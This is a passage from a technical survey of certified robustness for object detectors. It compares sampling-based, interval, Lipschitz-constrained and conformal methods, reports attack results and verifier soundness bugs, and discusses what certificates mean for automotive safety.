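The same approach can cover other errors if only the NMS check is changed. To exclude false detections, Liu and colleagues require every candidate that might pass the score threshold to overlap some ground-truth box by at least τ. They tested this on ten images with YOLO11x. The method certified 92.31% of robust cases under uniform and Gaussian noise, and 85.71% under noise that changes a few scattered values. These percentages match 12 of 13 and 12 of 14 cases, so the test is probably too small for a firm conclusion. They also describe a check for label errors but report no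 results for it.

### Random noise and attackers

The guarantee covers random noise, but not an attacker who chooses the perturbation. Liu and colleagues' comparison suggests that the difference is large. They attacked the detectors with projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the network's gradients to search for the most damaging image within the same noise limits. On average, the lowest IoU the attack reached differed from the method's lower bound by 0.42 to 0.53, depending on the model and noise level.

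They present these gaps as a measure of precision, and their gaps are smaller than those of the sampling method they compare against. But the gaps suggest that the attack pushed the IoU of many objects below the lower bound. For YOLO11x at the lower noise level, the average gap was 0.49, although about 374 of the 527 objects had a lower bound above 0.5. If the bounds had held, most objects would have needed a nearly perfect IoU under attack to produce a gap this large. More likely, the attack pushed the IoU far below the bound, often by making the object disappear.

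This does not violate a guarantee about random noise, and Liu and colleagues say their method doesn't address worst-case attacks. They argue that a detector that withstands common perturbations with high probability is acceptable in practice, and that demanding robustness to every perturbation often makes a network much less accurate. They name the assumed noise distribution as a limitation. Their theory holds for any distribution one can sample from independently, so it could also cover random changes in brightness or blur.

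Their comparison with median smoothing needs the same caution. On 50 COCO images with Gaussian noise, their bounds were 0.02 to 0.06 closer to the attack's results than the bounds from smoothing. At the higher noise level, all the objects they certified withstood random noise, compared with 96% to 97% of those certified by smoothing. But this test does not account for the main advantage of smoothing, that its guarantee covers every perturbation within a radius.

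The noise was also far too weak for smoothing to guarantee much. At the lower noise level, the standard deviation was 1/765, about 190 times smaller than in Chiang and colleagues' experiments. With 2,000 noisy copies, median smoothing could cover an ℓ2 distance of only about 0.0033, which is smaller than a one-level change in a single colour value. Liu and colleagues calculate that smoothing would need about 3.9 billion samples to certify a radius of 2/255 with this noise. The number is so high because the radius is six times the standard deviation, whereas smoothing normally uses much more noise for a given radius.

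### Would a plain test do?

For random noise, we can run the complete detector, including NMS, and count its failures, as in the earlier example with 1,000 perturbed images. If the detector fails for more than 2% of perturbations, the chance of n successes in a row is below 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 2% at n = 194. After 194 runs without a failure, we can state with 98% confidence that at most 2% of perturbations make the detector miss the object. Liu and colleagues obtain the same guarantee from 37,000 samples.

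They report that a standard sampling method, known as the scenario approach, would need more than 11 million samples. That figure comes from treating the overlap of each of the 25,200 candidates as a separate unknown. But the question concerns a single number, the best IoU between the object and any box of the right class in the final list. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues also give the formula for estimating one number. With both error levels at 2%, it requires 854 samples:

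| Method | Samples for 98% of perturbations at 98% confidence |
|---|---|
| Plain test without failures | 194 |
| Scenario approach, one unknown | 854 |
| Liu and colleagues' full method | 37,000 |
| Scenario approach, one unknown per candidate | about 11.6 million |

With 37,000 successful runs, a plain test would support the much stronger claim that at most about 0.011% of perturbations hide the object. It would also certify objects that the full method rejects because its ranges are too wide. The test can bound the overlap too, since the lowest IoU in the runs is a lower bound with the same guarantee.

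The extra steps have some value because the ranges describe the network's output before any filtering. An engineer could use one set of ranges to try different NMS thresholds on the same image, or to switch from missed objects to false detections, without running the network again. The guarantee from the first two steps holds for all these questions at once, even if the engineer chooses them after seeing the samples. A plain test has to account for each question separately, although this takes few extra runs if the questions are fixed in advance. For 100 questions about one image, 422 failure-free runs would be enough.

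When the NMS check fails, it also identifies a poor candidate that could delete the good one, or shows that the good candidate's own score might drop too low. This can help someone improve the detector, but it does not strengthen the guarantee.

### Are the certificates sound?

In their review of earlier work, Brückner and colleagues write that this method "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". In formal verification, a method is sound if it never certifies a network as safe when some input in the perturbation set violates the property. The criticism is correct by that definition, because the 37,000 samples can all miss an image that hides the object. The PGD results suggest that such images are common.

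Liu and colleagues do not claim soundness in this sense. They define the problem as finding a guarantee that holds for a stated share of random perturbations at a stated confidence, and they acknowledge that such methods cannot give deterministic guarantees. They call the NMS check "sound", meaning that the proof covers every output within the estimated ranges. The conflict is mostly about what a certificate should guarantee. Even so, someone who reads only the verdict "safe" could easily mistake it for a worst-case guarantee.

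For small ReLU networks, Liu and colleagues use formal verification in the refinement step, replacing the sampled distance with a lower bound computed from the network's weights. They report that refinement again raised the guaranteed IoU when they tested this on a six-layer runway detector. This version aims at a worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't scale to the YOLO models.

### Detectors without NMS

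Proving that an object is never missed would be simpler for detectors that work without NMS, such as YOLO26 in one of its modes. Without rule 2, no candidate can delete another, so the second condition for the safe set disappears. In the example, the detector would report both A and B, and A alone would be enough to prove that it finds the object.

Without NMS, proving that the output contains nothing else would be harder. Better boxes would no longer delete duplicates, so the verifier would have to show that every duplicate's score stays below the threshold on every perturbed image. In the example, B's score always exceeds 0.25, so B would appear in the output as a badly placed box.

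The networks that Elboher and colleagues verified also need no NMS, but only because they always return exactly one box. Neither Brückner and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested a detector that handles several objects and has learned to avoid duplicates. Worst-case proofs for such models may require better verifiers, since newer detectors often contain attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other. The image classifiers with attention in the 2025 competition had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and took images of 32 by 32 pixels. Sampling avoids this problem because it needs only the network's outputs, so Liu and colleagues' method could probably cover a detector without NMS after a change to its second step.

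## Changing the detector so that it can be certified

A verifier can fail to certify a robust detector because the ranges it computes are too wide. In the VerifIoU tests, verification with plain ranges certified none of the runway boxes, even for noise of a tenth of a pixel level. Developers can use a verifier that spends more computation to get tighter ranges, or they can train a new detector whose ranges are easier to keep tight.

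### Training with interval bounds

To see why ranges widen, describe each one by its centre μ and its half-width r. A layer with weights W and bias b turns them into

new μ = Wμ + b

new r = |W| r

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives these formulas and notes that a ReLU simply acts on both ends of the range. Positive and negative weights can cancel in the centre but never in the half-width. If the absolute weights into every neuron add up to 3, and no ReLU cuts a range short, noise of 1/255 grows to a half-width of 3¹⁰/255 ≈ 232 after ten layers. If they add up to 1.2, it grows to only 0.024.

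Training can keep these sums small. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, 2019) computes the score ranges during training and minimizes a loss based on the worst case, in which the right class gets its lowest possible score and the other classes get their highest. Wider ranges increase this loss, so training narrows them.

The small network from the first section had the margin m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. The computed lower limit of this margin was −0.5, although the true minimum was 0.5. If training shrinks the weights on h₁ and h₂ from 1 to 0.7, the lower limit becomes 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1 and the proof succeeds without case splitting. The network also responds less to its input, since the margin now falls to 0.8 instead of 0.5. In a real network, this loss of sensitivity can reduce accuracy.

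Tighter bounds exist, but plain ranges remain the usual choice for training because they are easier to optimize, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). Recent methods combine plain ranges with training on attacked images, then use a branch-and-bound verifier for the final proof. Using *CTBench*, a benchmark for such methods, Mao et al. (2025) found that reducing the regularization in the right way is crucial, especially at large perturbation radii.

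A detector's loss has separate terms for confidence, class and position, and the property to be certified determines which of them need a worst-case version. To certify that no object is missed, training has to raise the lowest confidence, class margin and IoU that a perturbation can produce for a candidate near the object. If only the confidence were bounded, a perturbation could still move the box. Ruling out false detections requires lowering the highest possible confidence of every candidate elsewhere, which can mean hundreds of candidates per image.

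In *Towards Certified Object Detectors* (2025), Nirala and Sarkar applied interval training to a detector. According to Lébé and colleagues, Nirala and Sarkar trained and certified a modified YOLOv2 that finds runways in 128 by 128 pixel crops from LARD, a collection of landing-approach images. The certificates cover ℓ∞ perturbations, which IoUCert's tests on larger networks did not include. Brückner and colleagues classify the runway detector as a toy model, and Lébé and colleagues think such methods cannot yet be applied to large detectors and datasets.

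### Limiting how far each layer can stretch a change

Lébé and colleagues limit the network's sensitivity through its design. A network g is L-Lipschitz if, for every image x and change δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so a chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the layer can lengthen any vector.

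Dividing the weights by this value would satisfy the limit, but the layer might then shrink most other vectors. Ten layers that each halve a signal leave 0.1% of it. LipSSD, a constrained version of the SSD detector, therefore pushes all the singular values towards 1. It reshapes each convolution's weights into a matrix M and repeatedly replaces M with

1.5 M − 0.5 M MᵀM

This step turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. Repeating it takes a value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999, while a value of 1 stays the same. A final scaling factor makes the whole convolution 1-Lipschitz.

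LipSSD also changes the other layers. It replaces ReLU with GroupSort, which preserves the norm of the values because it only sorts them within small groups. Most pooling layers return the square root of the sum of squares in each window. LipSSD keeps one max-pooling layer because its windows overlap, and the new pooling would not work there. Each input to that layer can affect nine windows, so its Lipschitz constant is √9 = 3, which triples the limit for everything after it.

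Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary SSD. The finished weights fit into ordinary convolutions, so the detector runs as fast as before.

The part of the network that predicts box offsets has no such Lipschitz limit, because researchers do not yet know how well Lipschitz networks can perform regression. A classifier can meet the limit by using small scores, since multiplying all of its scores by 0.01 leaves the top label unchanged. Box coordinates cannot be shrunk in this way because their scale determines where the box is. If a box edge has to move 20 pixels when the image changes by 1, the output of a 1-Lipschitz network that gives coordinates in pixels cannot change enough.

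### What the constraint achieved under attack

Lébé and colleagues tested their detectors on KITTI's driving images and on LARD, both resized to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Every attack had an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, enough to change every colour value by about a seventh of a level. The PGD attacks target either the classification loss or the localization loss. The tables give AP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5, averaged over classes. SLipSSD rescales the convolutions, which improves accuracy but raises the Lipschitz constant. LipFCOS applies the same approach to FCOS, an anchor-free detector.

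| Attack on KITTI | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD | FCOS | LipFCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| PGD, classification | 22.9 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 35.1 | 69.0 |
| PGD, localization | 27.5 | 63.8 | 70.4 | 36.9 | 70.7 |
| DAG | 20.9 | 67.2 | 73.6 | 37.3 | 72.8 |
| Fabrication | 21.1 | 66.5 | 74.0 | 44.1 | 73.5 |
| Vanishing | 32.7 | 76.3 | 75.9 | 57.5 | 74.0 |
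| Mislabelling | 34.8 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 66.7 | 74.7 |

The attacks on LARD used 1,000 random test images, while the clean figures cover the full test set of about 52,000. Lébé and colleagues give no LARD results for DAG or mislabelling, probably because LARD has only one class, so an attacker has no wrong label to target.

| Attack on LARD | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD | FCOS | LipFCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
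| None (clean images) | 95.1 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 96.5 | 88.8 |
| PGD, classification | 2.6 | 17.2 | 22.4 | 16.0 | 67.1 |
| PGD, localization | 1.6 | 15.4 | 20.3 | 2.2 | 37.4 |
| Fabrication | 4.3 | 34.8 | 45.8 | 7.5 | 87.7 |
| Vanishing | 16.0 | 24.4 | 47.7 | 5.2 | 82.4 |

On KITTI, the constraint lowered LipSSD's clean AP by 3 points but more than doubled its AP under every attack. On LARD, where most runways are very small, LipSSD still lost more than three quarters of its AP to the two PGD attacks. LipFCOS kept more of its AP under attack there, but the constraint lowered its clean AP by almost 8 points. Its much lower AP under the localization attack suggests that the unconstrained box output is a weak point, although on KITTI the localization attack reduced AP less than the classification attack did.

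Clean AP dropped more on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes, falling from 78.7% to 56.6% for LipSSD and 65.1% for SLipSSD. One likely reason is that detectors normally start from weights already trained on another dataset, and the constrained networks cannot.

These results come from particular attacks and are not guarantees. Lébé and colleagues offer no certificate and name box regression, IoU matching and NMS as the obstacles to certification.

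### What a certificate would still need

The constraint is already enough to bound changes in class scores. In a network with Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of length ε changes the difference between two scores by at most √2 · L · ε. With L = 3 and ε = 1, the limit is about 4.2. SSD treats "background" as a class, so if a candidate's "car" score is 6 higher than its "background" score, no perturbation of this length can make SSD classify it as background.

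Training determines whether candidates have margins this large. LipSSD multiplies the scores by a temperature τ before computing the classification loss. With a high τ, even small differences between scores count as confident predictions, so training does little to enlarge the margins. Lowering τ makes the detector more robust but less accurate.

The next step would be to bound how much the box can change. The box output is a convolution, so one could compute its largest singular value after training. If this were 10, an offset could change by up to 10 × 3 × 1 = 30. In SSD's formula, with the constant v₁ set to 0.1, this would move the box's centre by three times the anchor's width. An IoU of 0.5 allows a sideways shift of only a third of the box's width. Even if the clean box were perfect and had the anchor's size, the singular value would have to be at most about 1.1.

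With limits on both scores and offsets, existing methods could complete the certification. IoUCert's formulas turn offset ranges into a lowest possible IoU, and the NMS check described earlier works with any set of output ranges. Since Lipschitz limits cover every perturbation within the radius, the certificate would be a worst-case guarantee. Nobody has yet built one, and the ranges might be too wide to prove much.

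Semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, is much easier to certify in this way because the number and position of the outputs are fixed and there are no boxes to match or suppress. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives every correctly labelled pixel a radius equal to its margin divided by √2 · L. No perturbation smaller than this radius can change the pixel's label.

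They also use the fact that the Lipschitz limit applies to all the outputs together. An attacker with budget ε can flip several pixels at once only if the squares of their radii add up to at most ε². Adding the squares in order, starting with the smallest radius and stopping before the total exceeds ε², gives the largest number of pixels that could flip. Take four pixels with radii of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and a budget of 0.7. Checked separately, three could flip. But 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.61 exceeds 0.7² = 0.49, so at most two can flip at the same time.

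The calculation adds almost nothing to the network's running time. Massena and colleagues report certificates in under 0.1 seconds for street images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing. The certificates are conservative because the proof allows for output changes that real images may never produce.

A shared perturbation budget could help certify detectors too, since an attacker who uses part of it to hide one pedestrian has less left to hide the next. But an attacker has only one margin to overcome to change a pixel's label, while there are several ways to make a detector lose a pedestrian, such as lowering its score, moving its box, or raising the score of a worse box so that NMS keeps that one instead. The certificate would need the size of the smallest perturbation that achieves any of these for each object.

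### Is the certified network still the one in use?

A proof about a simplified detector does not cover the original, as with average pooling in IoUCert. This matters most for the backbone, which does much of a detector's computation. Brückner and colleagues argue that the verification competition's YOLOv2 network still has a representative anchor-based output despite its smaller backbone. This supports the claim that their method can handle such outputs, but it does not show how robust the larger network is. Their YOLOv3 models are closer to practice because, apart from using average pooling, they follow YOLOv3-tiny, an existing compact design.

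Replacing activations and other building blocks raises a different problem, because it can mean giving up a newer and more accurate design. Cullen and colleagues note that interval methods have only recently begun to work with activations other than ReLU. Anchor-free outputs are also still hard for verifiers, but they are compatible with Lipschitz limits, which LipFCOS applies to most of its layers. Attention is a problem for both verifiers and Lipschitz limits. Lébé and colleagues excluded attention-based detectors because limiting the Lipschitz constant of attention is still an open problem.

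Lower resolution can reduce accuracy and change the task. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the YOLOv3 model for 64 by 64 images reached an AP of 86.6%, compared with 98.8% at 128 by 128. For the smaller size, Brückner and colleagues also had to crop the LARD images so that the runway measured at least 10 pixels. An aircraft's camera does not produce such crops, so another component has to find the runway's approximate position first, and the certificate does not cover that component's mistakes. LipSSD accepts images with 64 times as many pixels as the 128 by 128 YOLOv3 model does, but it has no certificate.

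A manufacturer can avoid the mismatch by installing the modified network and accepting its accuracy, just as it would have to install a smoothed detector together with its denoiser.

### The same design, trained again

Even two networks with the same design and training data can differ greatly in how often a verifier can certify them. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small image classifiers on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They did the same for classifiers that recognize frost in images of Mars. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

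The digit classifiers were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. With ℓ∞ noise of 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of images on average, but the standard deviation across networks was 28.9 points. For the Mars classifiers, that standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the noise. Le and Cao found that the largest improvement in certified robustness in 11 earlier papers was 9.85 points, and none of those papers reported confidence intervals.

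Choosing the best of several networks may not solve the problem. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves, the digit classifiers that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. For the Mars classifiers, the correlation was as low as 0.31. The Mars networks differed less from one another, so the choice of images probably affected their ranking more.

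Le and Cao tested only classifiers of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, trained without interval bounds or Lipschitz limits. Detectors, or networks trained for certification, might vary less or more. An image also counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time, so some of the variation may reflect how hard a network is to verify rather than how robust it is.

The finding is still a reason to be cautious about small differences between certified detectors. Brückner and colleagues certified all 50 images for their 64 by 64 YOLOv3 model and 42 for the 128 by 128 model under a brightness change of 0.3. They tested one trained network at each size, so the random seed could account for part of the gap of 16 percentage points. A manufacturer that retrains a detector on new images also has to verify it again, even if its AP has not changed.

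## Reading a finished certificate: what it excludes and what it leaves open

A supplier may offer a certificate as evidence that its detector is safe to use in a driving system. An assessor then has to work out which errors the proof rules out and for which images, and check that the proof applies to the detector that will run in the car.

### Which errors each method rules out

The table compares what a successful proof guarantees under each of the four main methods, regardless of how rarely proofs succeed. "Interval bounds" refers to VerifIoU and IoUCert. "Score verification" refers to the competition's YOLO benchmark, which Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. describe as a property of the network's raw output.

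| Error | Median smoothing | Interval bounds on IoU | Score verification | Sampling with NMS verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Excluded: a slot always holds a box with the right label and enough overlap | Excluded, but only for images with one object | Partly excluded: a candidate keeps its score, but NMS can still delete it | Partly excluded: random noise rarely hides the object, but an attack might |
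| Location error | Partly excluded: certified boxes stay in place, but another slot may gain a badly placed box | Excluded for the one box that the proof covers | Not addressed: the property does not limit how far a box moves | Partly excluded: a good box remains, but a badly placed one may appear beside it |
| Label error | Partly excluded: certified boxes keep their labels, but another slot may gain a wrong one | Partly excluded: IoUCert checks the top box's class, but VerifIoU's networks output no class | Partly excluded: one candidate keeps the right class, but others may add a wrong one | Partly excluded: the right label remains, but a wrong one may appear beside it |
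| False detection | Partly excluded: only for slots that are empty in nearly every noisy copy | Not addressed: the proof ignores all other boxes | Not addressed: the property does not limit the other scores | Partly excluded: a separate check exists, but only for random noise |
| Perturbations covered | Every image within an ℓ2 radius | Every image in the set | Every image in the set | At least 98% of random perturbations |
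| Detector covered | The smoothed detector, including its denoiser | A small network that returns one box | A small network before NMS | The original full-size detector |

For automatic braking, missed objects and false detections are both dangerous, because the car may fail to brake or brake needlessly. Median smoothing can exclude both errors at once only on images where every slot is certain either to hold a correct box or to stay empty.

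A supplier can fill these gaps by combining methods only if all the proofs concern the same detector and the same perturbations. If one proof shows that a smoothed detector never misses the pedestrian, and another shows that the original detector never reports one that isn't there, neither detector has both guarantees.

COMMIT's detection certificates for three-dimensional boxes are weaker than the median smoothing column suggests, because they do not check where the box is.

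### Perturbation sizes on one scale

When spread evenly over a whole image, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.36 changes each colour value by much less than 1/255, even though 0.36 is the larger number. A 416 by 416 colour image, a common input size for YOLOv3, has 416 × 416 × 3 = 519,168 values, so each would change by 0.36/√519,168 ≈ 0.0005, or about 0.13/255. Changing every value of a 640 by 640 image by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 4.3, which is about twelve times the radius of 0.36.

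The next table applies the same conversion to several published certificates, assuming colour images and counting 1/255 as one level.

| Certificate | Image size | Stated limit | Change per value, if equal | ℓ2 length of that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 416 × 416 | ℓ2 radius of 0.36 | 0.13 levels | 0.36 |
| VerifIoU, noise | 256 × 256 | 0.0004 per value | 0.10 levels | 0.18 |
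| Liu and colleagues, random noise | 640 × 640 | 1/255 per value | 1 level | 4.3 |
| IoUCert, brightness | 128 × 128 | 0.1 added to every value | 25.5 levels | 22 |

A larger number in the last column does not mean a stronger certificate. The brightness set contains the largest changes, but only of one kind. Liu and colleagues' noise typically has a length of about 2.5, and their guarantee leaves out up to 2% of random draws. Median smoothing covers changes in every direction, including a change of 92 levels to a single colour value, which exceeds the noise limits in the second and third rows.

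Cullen and colleagues give a rule for converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii. For an image with d values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d, while an ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only ε. Median smoothing would therefore need an ℓ2 radius of 4.3 to cover every change of up to 1/255 per value in a 640 by 640 colour image. With 2,000 noisy copies, that radius would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 1.7. Colour values only run from 0 to 1, so this noise would hide almost all of the image.

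### Why certified percentages cannot be ranked

Published results range from a certified AP of 4.18% for median smoothing to a certified share of 94.9% for YOLO11x under random noise. This does not mean that the second method is twenty times better.

The percentages often have different denominators. Liu and colleagues divided their 370 certificates by the 390 objects that YOLO11x kept finding in a million random tests. Dividing by all 527 objects in the images lowers the share to 70%. For IoUCert's runway detectors, Brückner and colleagues used only images that the detector already handled correctly, which raises the percentage. Selection can also lower it. For two of the competition's image classification benchmarks, the designers removed images that a simple verifier could certify, to make the task harder.

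Time limits can also leave images undecided. Ladner and colleagues list results for two classifiers of small images, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier certified 66.0% of images for the standard network and ran out of time on 6.6%. For a wider version, it certified 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%. If all the undecided images were safe, the totals would be 72.6% and 74.6%, so the wider network could be more robust.

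Small samples add uncertainty. If a verifier certifies 40 of 50 randomly chosen images, the share of similar images it would certify could plausibly be from 66% to 90%. Retraining the same design with a different random seed can also change the result.

Percentages are comparable only when the property, perturbation set, images and time limit are the same. Cullen and colleagues credit the verification competition with making such comparisons possible, but note that the competition leaves out randomized smoothing and Lipschitz methods.

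### What no such certificate covers

A certificate can guarantee that a perturbation will not remove a correct detection, but it does not cover objects that the detector misses on the clean image, and there can be many of these. At a score threshold of 0.8, Chiang and colleagues' best smoothed detector found only 21% of the objects in clean images. Even if a high share of those detections were certified, the guarantee would not cover the other 79% of objects.

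A certificate also applies to one image, which the car will almost never record again. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart ordinary images lie. Suppose a camera adds independent noise with a standard deviation of one level to every colour value. Two 416 by 416 photographs of the same motionless street then differ by about √2 · √519,168 / 255 ≈ 4.0, which is eleven times the radius of 0.36, so a certificate for the first photograph would not cover the second.

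Test-set results can still support a statistical claim. If the test images are a fair sample of what the car will see, a similar share of new images should be certifiable. But this claim depends on how the test images were collected, which no verifier can check.

Weather and occlusion usually fall outside the perturbation set. A set of brightness changes, for example, does not include raindrops, fog, glare from a wet road or a pedestrian half hidden behind a van. Movement is difficult to cover even when a set includes it. MetaRoom is a competition benchmark for verifying classifiers of indoor objects against camera motion. Examples of its perturbations include a rotation of 0.00025 degrees and a shift of 0.01 millimetres, a distance that a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers in less than a millionth of a second.

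All four methods also treat each frame separately, whereas the danger on the road often depends on how long an error lasts. A detector that loses a pedestrian for a single frame can recover 0.033 seconds later, but if it loses the pedestrian for a full second, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 14 metres. Suppose each of the 30 frames in that second has a guarantee that at most 2% of random perturbations hide the pedestrian. If the failures were independent, losing the pedestrian in all 30 frames would be practically impossible. But dirt on the lens affects every frame in the same way, so the chance of losing the pedestrian for the whole second could be as high as 2%.

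Finally, the detector may output the correct boxes too late. In the worst case, NMS compares every pair of candidates, which takes about 45,000 comparisons for 300 candidates and about 318 million for the 25,200 candidates of YOLOv3 at 640 by 640.

Baek, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Event Burst Trigger*, showed how an attacker can exploit this. They attacked SpikeYOLO, a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of complete pictures. They added bursts of events and many overlapping fake boxes to some of the training data. The trained detector then proposed a very large number of boxes whenever it received such a burst. NMS removed most of them but took up to 38 times as long.

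Baek and colleagues say the detector largely kept its accuracy. Its mean average precision fell by less than 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the loss could be almost ten percentage points. The attack requires access to the training data, so it does not show that faint pixel noise can cause the same delay. However, they cite earlier attacks that overload non-maximum suppression (NMS) in detectors for ordinary cameras.

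A verifier could help here by bounding how many candidates can pass the score threshold, since bound propagation already gives an upper limit for every score. None of the four methods in the table includes this check. A simpler protection is to cap the number of boxes that NMS processes, but then many fake boxes could displace the box for a real pedestrian.

### Errors in the verifier

A computer-generated proof can be wrong if the software that produced it is faulty. Such faults are hard to detect, because when a verifier declares a network safe and nobody finds a counterexample, one may still exist. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou certified every case in a benchmark of attention-based classifiers, but these results later turned out to be unsound.

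Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, got around this difficulty by planting failures in networks. They chose perturbed inputs in advance and trained each network to misclassify them but withstand attacks that used any other perturbation. They then ran strong attacks and kept only the planted failures that the attacks did not find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small classifiers. Any verifier that certifies one of these cases must contain an error.

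Three well-known verifiers did so:

| Verifier | False certificates, out of 206 cases | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, 2024 version | 7 or 10, depending on how it splits cases | Error in a shared software library |
| NeuralSAT | 4 or 10, depending on how it splits cases | The same error |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Unknown |

The library assumed that average-pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps. For networks where this was not true, it computed wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how their tool works with Gurobi's quadratic solver, but the cause remains unclear.

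Both findings are relevant to detectors because Brückner and colleagues made verification much faster by switching to average pooling, and Liu and colleagues use Gurobi to solve the quadratic problems in their NMS check. An assessor should ask which software versions produced a certificate, although the findings do not mean that either group's results are wrong. SoundnessBench contains only classifiers, so passing it would not show that the code for IoU or NMS is correct.

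The competition now includes a version of SoundnessBench among its scored benchmarks. In the 2026 regular track, the organizers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 cases, and 94 for NeuralSAT, which solved 2,637. These counts can include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second overall and had no recorded incorrect results.

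Rounding is another source of error. Many verification algorithms model the network with exact numbers, but the network runs on hardware that rounds. Ladner and colleagues explain that an input very close to the boundary of a property can count as a violation on one system but not on another. A car's processor may round more coarsely than the computer that ran the verifier, so the certificate should state which arithmetic it covers. The organizers eventually want to require verifiers to produce proofs of their "safe" verdicts that separate software could check.

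### Conformal prediction: average error on similar images

Conformal prediction provides another kind of guarantee for a detector, and suppliers may present it alongside certificates. It limits the average error on new images that resemble a set of calibration images, and does not use a perturbation set.

An engineer takes a trained detector and n annotated images that played no part in its training. The engineer also chooses a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of objects that their boxes fail to contain completely. Enlarging all boxes by a margin λ lowers this loss. The method picks the smallest margin for which

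(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on image i and α is the acceptable average. The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new image. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 images, so its expected loss is at most α. With 2,500 images and α = 5%, the average loss on the calibration images may be at most 4.96%.

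In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) extended this to detectors, where a score threshold determines which boxes remain. Their method sets that threshold first, then the margin around each box and the number of labels attached to it. They calibrated DETR, an attention-based detector, on 2,500 COCO images and tested it on another 2,500, with a limit of 10% on the combined error in position and label.

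The results depended heavily on the rule for pairing objects with predicted boxes. The table gives the best averages found for each rule. Enlargement is the square root of the factor by which the box's area increases, so a value of 2 means a box twice as wide and twice as high.

| Pairing rule | Boxes per image | Enlargement | Labels per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 26.4 | 1.06 | 44.3 |
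| Label only | 26.4 | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Both | 26.4 | 1.40 | 8.7 |

No single pairing rule achieved both the best position result and the best label result, so quoting only those two results would make the method seem to need barely larger boxes and hardly any extra labels. The enlargement of 1.06 also comes from a lenient loss, the average share of each object's area that its box leaves out. When boxes had to contain whole objects, the best enlargement was 1.58.

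The measured errors were within or very close to their limits, but the guarantee does not cover false detections. The detector returned about 26 boxes per image, while the COCO images Liu and colleagues used contained about five objects each, so most of the boxes were probably unnecessary. Andéol and colleagues explain that precision doesn't change steadily with the settings, so their method generally fails to control it.

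The approach is more practical when each image contains one object. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied it to two YOLO detectors with 640 by 640 pixel images. They had to enlarge the boxes by an average of 7 to 12 pixels per side to contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time, and the enlarged boxes contained it in 74% to 77% of cases.

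Because the error rate is an average, a rate of 5% could mean that the detector fails on every night-time image, if these make up 5% of the data. The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change, and Zouzou and colleagues stress that the calibration data must match the conditions of use. An attacker changes those conditions deliberately, so if every image the car receives has been tampered with, every detection could be wrong without contradicting the theorem.

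Conformal prediction's guarantee applies to new images but not to attacks, whereas a worst-case certificate covers attacks within its perturbation set, but only around a known image.

### Does a certificate make a detector secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not imply security. A certificate shows that the output is stable around the image the model received, but an attacker may have already altered that image. Suppose an attacker has erased a pedestrian before the image reaches a smoothed detector. The pedestrian's slot is now empty in nearly every noisy copy, so the software certifies that no small perturbation can make a pedestrian appear. This valid certificate makes a dangerous mistake look more trustworthy.

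They add that certificates can help attackers. Anyone who can see the certified radius knows which perturbations are not worth trying and can search elsewhere. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. More broadly, they worry that the word "guarantee" could lead users to neglect other protections, turning certification into what they call security theatre.

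They also accept that partial protection is better than none, but think the false sense of security could outweigh the benefit.

The erased-pedestrian problem arises only when the car computes certificates while driving. An assessor can instead use certificates for clean test images annotated with the correct answer. If the certified property refers to that ground truth, a worst-case certificate proves that no attacker who stays within the perturbation set can hide the annotated pedestrian. Cullen and colleagues accept that the output stays the same when an attacker keeps to the certified limit.

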